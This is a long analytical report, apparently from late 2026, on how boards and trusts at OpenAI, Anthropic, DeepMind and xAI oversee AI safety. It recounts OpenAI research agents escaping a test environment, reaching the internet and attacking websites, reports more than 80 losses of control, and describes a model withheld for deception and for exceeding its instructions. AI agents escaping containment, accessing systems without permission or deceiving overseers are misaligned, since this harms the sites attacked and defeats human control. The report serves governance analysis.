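OpenAI says it deliberately left off some of the safeguards it puts on public models because the test was meant to measure the most the models could do. This is a good reason to remove a filter that makes a model refuse, but not to leave out a monitor, which can watch a model and alert a human without lowering its score. Cost is a more likely reason. The security controls OpenAI announced in August, which include more monitoring, add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune (2026).

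### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its testing. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

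California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen" messages about selected incidents.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI was asked for comment on the day of the lawsuit but included no reply. OpenAI had already addressed some of the substance in August, when it said that the attack "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. It also said that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. That is a reasonable defence for the first escape in May, but it does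 much less to explain why testing resumed in July, after a team inside OpenAI had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet.

The number 80 is hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control", which could mean an agent that broke into a hospital database or one that read a file it should have left alone. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. But California says in its complaint that OpenAI and others have since found similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information.

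Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of not carrying out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. If a court agrees that this misled the public, OpenAI's voluntary policy will be enforceable through consumer law. California wants an injunction, repayment of gains and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000 for the two defendants together, although courts can count violations in ways that produce far larger sums. An injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

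### Why the committee did not stop the tests

No public evidence shows that anyone told the SSC about the agents' behaviour before 19 July. The security leaders who dealt with the crash early that month did not know what another team had seen in May, so a committee of outside directors probably did not know either. A lack of information therefore fits the committee's inaction better than the other two explanations do.

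The committee's main power was also badly suited to this danger. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the model would not have come up for a final review. The SSC's authority extends to how OpenAI develops models, but with no launch planned, it would have had to ask about testing on its own initiative.

The committee could probably have avoided some of its ignorance. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring the models it used internally. A director could have thought to ask which tests the monitors did not cover without imagining 700 agents attacking a company. If the committee never asked, it missed an easy chance to learn more, though this is much clearer after the attack than it was before.

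Incentives better explain the decisions of OpenAI's staff and executives, who left the monitors off and restarted the tests within days of a crash. A company in less of a hurry might have done neither. These decisions support California's claim about OpenAI's culture more than any claim about the directors' motives. Even the case that incentives drove the staff is incomplete, because people who thought they were repairing an ordinary fault would also have resumed work quickly.

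The committee knew about the problem afterwards. OpenAI said that it regularly briefed the SSC on the new controls, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the SSC was overseeing the company's review. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August. It says this work came at "significant cost". The information explanation predicts this kind of change once directors learn of a danger. But the public learned of it in the same week, so executives who feared the reaction of regulators and customers had reasons to slow down regardless of what the committee wanted.

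OpenAI's new rules for incidents may help more in the long run. When monitors raise a severe alert, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and approve restarting it. Its public summary of these changes does not cover when staff must tell the SSC about an alert, which was the missing step in July.

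### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not go ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Reports differ on whether OpenAI postponed or cancelled the release. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls it a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model.

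The evidence on Astra 6.1 came from OpenAI's own researchers. The model had become more persistent, which is useful in long tasks but also made it more likely to exceed its instructions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. Three days before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without permission. The pause lasted until 1 October.

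OpenAI has not named the person who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his delegate should have made it, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Neither NPR nor Jackson mentions the SSC, and Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning the company made it alone. The decision cannot be one of the two formal delays Kolter described, because he testified four months before it was made.

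The committee may still have influenced the decision. If executives expected it to reject the model, they had a reason to withdraw the model first and avoid a formal defeat. The public record would then look the same whether the committee was powerful or nobody had consulted it.

The cost is also unknown, but it was probably modest. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it, so it gave up only the extra revenue from an upgrade. In the earlier example, a board that heard an alarm held back a model worth 10 if it gave public harm more than about 7% of its full weight. If the upgrade adds only 2 to what the company already earns, that threshold falls to about 1.4%. Almost any board would meet it, so the decision is weak evidence of a strong mission.

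OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be cautious, since few businesses want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. But Altman was also due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference that day, and a company interested only in publicity might have preferred to show developers a new model.

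In July, staff saw signs of danger that the leaders responsible did not know about, and the tests continued. In September, researchers' concerns reached the people deciding on the release, and they held the model back. This contrast supports the information explanation for OpenAI as a company. It is weaker evidence about the board, because nobody has shown that directors took part, and the July events had already made everyone at OpenAI more cautious.

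Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. The next model with bad results may be worth much more than an upgrade, and the public would again depend on executives to report those results honestly and act on them.

### What outside auditors could add

OpenAI is one of six companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported this month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements a voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

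An auditor could give the SSC a source of information that does not pass through Altman. In the earlier example of concerns passing up through managers, directors heard about roughly four in ten. An auditor who independently found half of the other six would raise that to about seven in ten. Comparing a list of all tests with a list of monitored tests would have exposed the gap in monitoring that mattered in July, without the auditor having to predict an attack.

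The benefit depends on who receives the auditor's report. At listed American companies, financial auditors report to a committee of independent directors, because executives would otherwise control the people checking their accounts. If OpenAI's safety auditor reports to the chief executive, the SSC could learn no more than before. The SSC should be able to choose the auditor, receive the full report and meet the auditor without executives present. Even then, an auditor whom the company pays and can replace will have some reason to soften its criticism.

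On the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that it had separately arranged for four outside evaluators to monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). If the arrangement covers only models that OpenAI plans to sell, it would not have covered the research model that led the July attack.

### Records that would settle the matter

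The most important missing evidence is the SSC's minutes and briefing papers from May to July 2026. They would show when the committee first heard about agents communicating or reaching the internet, and whether anyone had told it that some tests ran without monitors. If the first mention is on 20 July, the explanation that the committee lacked information is right about the attack. If the committee had a clear warning in June and let the tests continue, its members would have to explain why, and there would be much more reason to suspect commercial pressure.

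OpenAI's list of more than 80 losses of control would be more useful if it gave the dates when staff noticed each one and when the Safety and Security Committee heard about it. A long and growing gap between those dates would suggest that executives were not keeping the committee informed. Representative Greg Casar has complained that OpenAI did not give him the logs he asked for. Logs of the agents' activity would help outsiders understand the models, but the company's emails and incident reports would be better evidence of who ignored the losses of control.

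The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the final decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would show who stopped the release, and OpenAI's sales forecast would show how much revenue it expected to lose. OpenAI could also publish the dates, reasons and lengths of the SSC's two formal delays, which would reveal little to competitors because those models are in the past. A delay of several months to a model that OpenAI expected to earn billions would be the best evidence yet that the committee can put safety ahead of money.

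## Whether Anthropic's trust can overrule its founders and investors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can act only through the directors it appoints, who make their own decisions, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, states that the Trust can stop company decisions. The two descriptions are compatible if the Trust's directors stop those decisions by voting proposals down.

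### Who votes on what since the listing

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 with five classes of common stock. The table follows the cover of Anthropic's October prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
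| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Full |

The Trust's Class T share has no vote on general matters, and the founders' Class F share has no vote on the Trust's four seats. Selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute either class.

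The Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can decide how it votes (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member. The company told Dina that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

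According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders' share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares if a majority of the founders cannot agree. That share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days, but the Trust's share has no expiry date.

The founders' voting power is somewhat above 50.1% because they also own Class A shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the filing's exhibits that also let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

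### If the Trust wants a new chief executive

On paper, the Trust can get Dario Amodei dismissed as chief executive. Only the board can dismiss him, but the Trust elects four of the seven directors, and four votes are enough if all seven vote. Those directors don't have to do what the Trust wants, though it can generally replace any who refuse and try again.

The Trust can fill three board seats on its own, the same number as the founders. The Associated Press reported that it can fill a fourth only with the consent of a committee the founders are expected to control. If that committee kept rejecting candidates, the board would have six members and could split evenly.

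A motion to dismiss Amodei as chief executive would ordinarily fail if the vote tied. The chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing, but loops notes an exception for conflicts of interest, and a vote on his own job is an obvious one. If Amodei did not vote, the Trust's three directors would outvote the other two.

If Amodei were dismissed as chief executive, the founders could not reverse the decision at a stockholders' meeting, because stockholders do not appoint the chief executive. They could keep him on the board alongside his successor. They could also make the company impossible to run without him, as Altman's supporters did at OpenAI in 2023, and no class of shares protects the Trust against that.

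### If investors want faster releases

Investors lose this dispute as long as the founders agree, because the founders' single share outvotes the Class A holders combined. Amazon and Google, which together own 28% of the stock by Zinner's figures, cannot vote because they hold Class N stock.

A split among the founders would change the result. If three of them favoured the investors' candidates, three opposed them and one abstained, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, and the public could fill all three seats. The Trust's four directors would still outnumber those three, so investors cannot win a majority of the board even if the founders disagree. If the Trust's fourth seat were empty, investors could hold at most half the board, three seats out of six.

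Investors have more influence over Anthropic's money. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the public copy. If the board held back a model for a year, Anthropic might miss a target and lose the financing. But the listing has made this threat much weaker for now. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from the offering and the accompanying private share sale, while $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September. Google's purchase of $10 billion in shares also used up half of the $20 billion in conditional financing it still had on offer.

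The founders may also want faster releases. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A delay that lowered the price by 5% would cost each founder about $1 billion, or $200 million counting only the fifth of their wealth they have not promised to give away. Such a loss would probably matter less to people this rich than a similar percentage loss would to an engineer. But they are still investors, and the documents protect the board much better from the other investors than from the founders.

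### If the founders want to change the Trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, argued before the listing that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust. It objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, Mowshowitz raised a newer version of this concern, that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Popular AI describes the employees' Class E shares more narrowly, as carrying votes on "specified protections".

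According to the prospectus cover, Class T elects and removes the Trust's directors, and Class F expressly has no vote on them. Employees vote only on limited matters. The founders and staff therefore cannot together choose the Trust's directors, and they have no procedure for overturning those directors' decisions. They could override the Trust, if at all, only by changing its powers.

Anthropic's founders and investors would struggle to remove the Trust's powers by amending the company's charter. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change its powers, and the Trust holds the only Class T share. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong analysis of earlier versions of the charter, concluded that Class T would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower the holder in the meantime.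 A reading of the September 2026 charter by loops reached a similar conclusion. A merger could avoid the class vote, but the board has to approve a merger first, and most of the board answers to the Trust.

The remaining document is the trust agreement, where loops thought any override had to be. Its drafters had acknowledged that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. According to Rijo, Anthropic filed agreements for both the Trust and the founders with its prospectus on 26 October, as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The trust agreement was private when loops published in early October, and people who still describe it that way are out of date.

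The founders' power depends on the size of that majority and on whose votes count. Suppose, for example, that the agreement requires 75% of the general vote. The founders hold 50.1%, so they would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the public's Class A votes. If the agreement required 85%, they would need about 70% of those votes. Under either rule, the founders could block any change but would need investors' help to make one.

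If Mowshowitz is right, the approval of the founders and the employees is enough. This would protect the Trust well from investors, who could no longer remove the trustees alone, so Fried's prediction that the trustees would back down when investors threatened to remove them would lose much of its force. But the Trust would then depend on the people it is meant to check. Employees who joined for the mission would probably refuse to help the founders weaken it, and others might too, but they would all be voting on a proposal from their own bosses. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, so anyone who left for a rival in protest would give up their vote.

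The cover page does not give the threshold or list the matters on which employees vote, so it cannot confirm Mowshowitz's claim. His reading is plausible, since it is hard to see why Anthropic would create a special class of voting stock for employees unless their consent mattered to something important. But the employees' vote may instead have the opposite effect, making the Trust harder to change by adding another required approval. Only the agreement's amendment clause would show which reading is correct.

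Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust ceases to exist. According to KSL, if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. However, the new holder would choose most of the directors and might not care how they carried out that duty.

### Who the trustees are, and the seats they left empty

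Of the five original trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, remains. Jason Matheny left in 2023 and Paul Christiano in 2024. Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action, and Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, left later. In a parting statement published by Anthropic, Robinson said he was impressed by how far the commitment to safety "has endured as Anthropic has scaled and evolved".

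Their replacements, including Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, know more about governments and economies than about AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, joined early in 2026, but Lichtenberg no longer listed him among the four sitting trustees in October. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security as part of a group of scientists, joined that month (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

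Anthropic describes the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Trustees with these backgrounds should be good at judging whether an executive is trustworthy or a political risk is real, but they would need help judging whether a test of a model's honesty had measured the right thing. Christiano could have made that judgment himself, but he is now at OpenAI.

The Trust has also been slow to use its main power. The table counts the directors it had chosen among those then in office.

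| Date | Change on Anthropic's board | The Trust's directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins Jay Kreps, a software executive | 2 of 5 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 3 of 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |

Kreps's seat was still empty in early October, when loops urged the trustees to fill it. By then, Trust-appointed directors had made up a majority of the sitting board for less than seven weeks in the company's history. The delay may be innocent, because few people are qualified, free of conflicts and willing to serve. But the Trust had five months to propose someone. If the founders' consent was already necessary and they withheld it, the vacancy would reflect badly on them. If the trustees proposed nobody, that would be evidence that they did not think they needed a majority.

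### Refusing the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of Claude. *The Filing*, published on thesythesis.ai, reports that the company had a contract with his department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was willing to keep working with the military but objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and fire at targets without human control. Dario Amodei publicly refused to give way on either.

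Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws (*Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*). Losing the $200 million contract would have cost Anthropic little, since by the third quarter it earned about that much in a day. The sanctions were a larger danger because they might have forced the department's suppliers to stop using Claude. After the injunction in March, a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*).

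*The Filing* argues that the Pentagon captured Anthropic's mission before Wall Street could, which is hard to reconcile with what happened to the disputed terms. *The Trust*, a post on a personal blog, more accurately says that the two specific refusals survived a serious test, but that anyone who thought Anthropic would not work with the military at all was mistaken.

Amodei's public refusal does not show whether the directors voted on it or anyone consulted the trustees. A board would normally discuss a fight with its own government, and two of the founders sit on Anthropic's. In February the Trust had chosen only three of the six directors, so its appointees lacked the majority needed to force the founders to stand firm. Either the founders wanted to, or other directors sided with the Trust's appointees.

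### Holding back a model that finds security flaws

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave access only to selected organisations that would use it to repair their systems. Selling it to everyone would have brought in more money at first. In its first Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) says defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

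Under the safety policy Anthropic had used until that February, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether to release a model with dangerous abilities. They had to tell the board and the Trust their decision before going ahead. If the same arrangement still applied in April, the trustees would have been informed of the restriction but would not have made the decision. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so again the Trust had not appointed a majority of the directors.

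The restriction is weaker evidence of principle than the Pentagon dispute, because a board guided by money could have made the same choice. A company whose product helped criminals break into hospitals would face lawsuits and probably new laws. The chosen organisations also included valuable customers, and the delay gave Anthropic time to improve its safeguards before a wider sale.

### Loosening the safety policy

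Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, tying each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. Its central promise was that Anthropic would stop training more capable models if the safeguards were not ready in time. Outsiders could hold the company to this promise more easily than to a mission statement because it specified what Anthropic would do and when.

The company has revised the policy several times. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated attackers among its own staff. It made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. It separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put most of the strict measures in the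 second group. It argued that a pause by one careful developer would let less careful ones set the pace. The new version added regular public risk reports, and according to *The Filing*, the Trust can request an outside review of them.

The formal roles are clearer here than in the other two cases. Under the policy's amendment rule before the February change, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, Jared Kaplan, could propose changes, and the board could approve them in consultation with the Trust. Both officers belonged to what became the Founder LLC. The trustees could only advise, so Anthropic could have weakened the policy over the objection of every trustee without breaking any rule.

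The incentive explanation predicts that boards will loosen commitments shortly before they raise money. Anthropic's timing fits, since it confidentially filed for its public offering on 1 June, about fourteen weeks after loosening its own commitments. But a board that cared only about the offering would have settled with the Pentagon, and in the same week that Anthropic loosened those commitments, it was refusing Hegseth, under the same six directors and with the same offering ahead of it.

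Competition explains better than a general appetite for money why Anthropic gave up the pause in training but refused two military uses. Refusing those uses did not require it to fall behind in building models, whereas a pause would have. The founders have long believed that they can make AI safer only from the front of the field. If they reasoned from that belief, they could sincerely give up the pause and keep the limits on weapons. The same belief makes them least likely to show restraint where a dangerous model would most require it. A trustee who did not share it would have been useful in February, but the trustees had no vote.

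### Whether founder control protects the mission

Supporters of the Founder LLC can point out that its members have given up more than most founders do. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, among the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. Special shares would let a co-founder donate 98% of their stock and still help control the company, whereas with ordinary shares their votes would shrink with each donation. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the filing as describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Pentagon dispute is fair evidence for this, since they accepted a real risk when there was no Trust majority to make them do so.

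The other reading is that founder control makes the Trust secondary. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them leave. The record up to December 2026 is consistent with this view. The Trust has shown no public sign of overruling the founders, it went months without a majority of sitting directors, and it apparently needs the founders' cooperation to fill its last seat.

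The founders may be protecting the mission well, and the Trust may still be unable to do much if they stop. Anthropic created the Trust because good intentions can change under pressure, so the founders' good conduct so far is not much reassurance. The Trust is weakest against a united group of founders who sincerely believe they must move faster, and strongest against investors, whom the founders already keep out.

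This could change quickly. If four independent-minded directors held the Trust's seats, they could dismiss the chief executive or refuse a change to the safety policy, even if the founders objected. A disagreement among the founders would also strengthen the Trust, because public shareholders would then decide the general vote and the Trust's directors would be the only stable bloc on the board.

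### What would show which reading is right

The amendment clause of the trust agreement matters most because it should show what majority can change or end the Trust, whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards that majority, and whether employees vote to permit a change or only to block one. Anyone can check these terms without waiting for a crisis. The final charter should also show whether the chief executive still breaks ties and what happens when the founders' committee rejects a nominee.

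The Trust's next choice of director will also be evidence of whether the trustees want a board able to challenge the founders. Appointing an AI safety researcher with no ties to the founders would suggest that they do, while a long vacancy or the appointment of a friend of the Amodeis would suggest that they don't.

The best evidence about past decisions would be the board's minutes from the last week of February 2026 and anything the trustees wrote about the new safety policy. The Trust was secondary in practice if the trustees objected and the board went ahead, but it had real influence, even without a majority, if the board changed the draft because of them. Anthropic also reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. When the trustees heard about each one would show whether they learn of dangers in time to act.

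The Trust already writes a closing commentary for Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report. In the report's foreword, Daniela Amodei says she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". The trustees could use their next commentary to list the decisions on which Anthropic consulted them and say where they disagreed.

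## How conduct compares under different legal forms and owners

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given up some revenue and weakened some promises, but nobody can know what either would have done as an ordinary company. The closest substitute is to compare them with companies that have no charity or trust above the board. *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study by Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, makes this comparison. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI in the public interest, published it in November 2026.

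### Lévesque's three companies

Lévesque compares Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic. She describes each company's legal structure and compares its conduct with its stated mission. She concludes that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension between mission and profit in favour of financial interest. Because this is a lawyer's comparison of cases and not a statistical test, her conclusion depends on which episodes count as conflicts between the two.

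In *Coming Soon*, a summary published two weeks before the study, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken the companies' incentive to put their missions first. But she thinks listings will also help outsiders hold the companies to their promises, because shareholders can campaign for changes and securities law requires more disclosure.

Much of the pressure she describes comes from the cost of AI. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI's loss in 2024 was larger than its revenue. This explanation doesn't fit Google very well, because Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 and can pay for AI research with its advertising income. DeepMind should therefore have had the most room for caution. If it behaved like the other two, either competition matters more than the need for outside capital,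 or Google's financial freedom made up for its lack of a mission structure, but three companies are too few to tell which.

Lévesque's claim that structure alone does not force companies to follow their missions is well supported, because a few clear failures are enough to establish it. The claim that companies always choose money over their missions is harder to defend, and Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military uses of Claude is a fairly good counterexample.

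Neither claim shows that the structures make no difference. Suppose a mission structure triples the chance that a board refuses a lucrative but dangerous release, from 10% to 30%. If each of the three companies faces one such decision, and two of them have a mission structure, the chance that all three go ahead is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%. A researcher could easily see all three go ahead and miss the structure's large effect.

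Founders who worried about AI chose these structures, and they might have been just as careful with an ordinary charter. This makes the structures look more effective than they are. But market pressure pushes all three companies towards the same decisions, which hides whatever the structures add.

### The Pentagon's offer to several kinds of company

In early 2026 the US defence department sought similar terms from AI companies with very different owners, the closest thing to an experiment in the industry's record. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google signed a deal in April letting the department use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. Only Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.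 OpenAI said its contract kept limits on both, so the terms may not have been identical.

Legal form does not predict these answers, since OpenAI also has a mission structure and did not refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* suggests one reason is that the 2025 restructuring gave OpenAI more room to pursue profit. But Anthropic's structure does not obviously explain its refusal, because the Trust had chosen only half of the directors at the time, and the founders' views explain it better.

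Alphabet's directors could lawfully have rejected the contract, but nothing obliged them to, and no outside body could overrule them. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, resigned over the deal. A pledge in Google's public AI principles not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, might have helped the objectors, but Google had deleted it in February 2025.

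### Safety grades

The broadest comparison of safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven academics and policy experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. An A is worth 4 points and an F 0. The table combines scores reported by eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

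| Company | Legal form | Score out of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects most directors | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | PBC under a charity's control | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary listed corporation | 2.01 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary private company | 0.47 |

Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, all ordinary companies, came between Google DeepMind and xAI. The French company Mistral came last.

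Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with mission structures, took the top two places in the index. If legal form had nothing to do with the ranking, the chance of this would be one in 36, because nine companies make 36 possible pairs. The result is partly circular, since the index counts a company's structure as one of its governance indicators. But Anthropic had the best grade in five of the six areas and OpenAI had the best in the other, risk assessment, so their lead does not come from governance alone.

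A more serious problem is that the two differ from most of the others in many ways besides legal form. Google DeepMind is the ordinary company most like them, with a long history of safety research and plenty of money. It scored only 0.27 points below OpenAI and 1.54 points above DeepSeek. Wealth and an established safety team seem to matter more than who elects the directors. Among the top three companies alone, the ordinary one would come last a third of the time by chance.

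Legal form made no visible difference to how companies treated the promises that would be hardest to keep. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Only the first two have mission structures, so the finding supports Lévesque's argument. No company scored above C- for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", even though it had refused the Pentagon's terms.

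The index is a limited test of boards because its grades cover published policies and research more than directors' decisions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the index to put reputational pressure on companies. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The reviewers also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

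### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

The index's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. Google bought the London company in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders later sought more independence by negotiating for a different legal structure. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, the options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

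DeepMind's leaders had little bargaining power. Google owned the company and paid for its research, and in 2019 wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The leaders could threaten to resign, but they could not take the computers or the intellectual property with them. Google's refusal to give up control does not imply hostility to safety, since few owners would give up control of a business they had funded for years without getting something in return.

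As directors of a subsidiary, DeepMind's leaders could influence its research and argue with Google, but could not stop Google from using their work, replacing them or reorganising the company. In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Nolan reports that Google did not name another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, reports directly to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputes this and says DeepMind will keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

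DeepMind's failed talks with Google suggest that founders have to secure a mission structure before they need an owner's permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders wrote theirs before most of the investors arrived, while DeepMind's leaders asked for one after the sale. If the talks had succeeded, researchers could also have used an independent DeepMind with Google's money to study how a mission structure works when capital is not scarce.

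### How xAI gave up its benefit status

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was a benefit corporation for about thirteen months, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). It incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary business and became a benefit corporation the next month. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment". It ended that status in May 2024 without announcing the change. From November 2024 until at least May 2025, xAI still described itself in court as a benefit corporation, in litigation that accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission. This may have been a lawyer's mistake.

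While xAI was a benefit corporation, its directors could weigh society's interests against the owners' profits. The Decoder reported that Nevada law also required a yearly outside assessment and a public report. According to Gizmodo, a shareholder could enforce the company's public purpose through a "benefit enforcement proceeding". But no trust or charity chose any of the directors, and nobody outside the company had to approve its decision to give up the status.

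xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month that it dropped the status. The timing fits the incentive explanation, though there is no public evidence that investors asked for the change. It is also hard to say what difference the change made to safety. In the previous edition of the safety index, Fortune (2025) reported, xAI came fourth of eight companies, a year and a half after it had become an ordinary company. It fell to seventh of nine only in July 2026.

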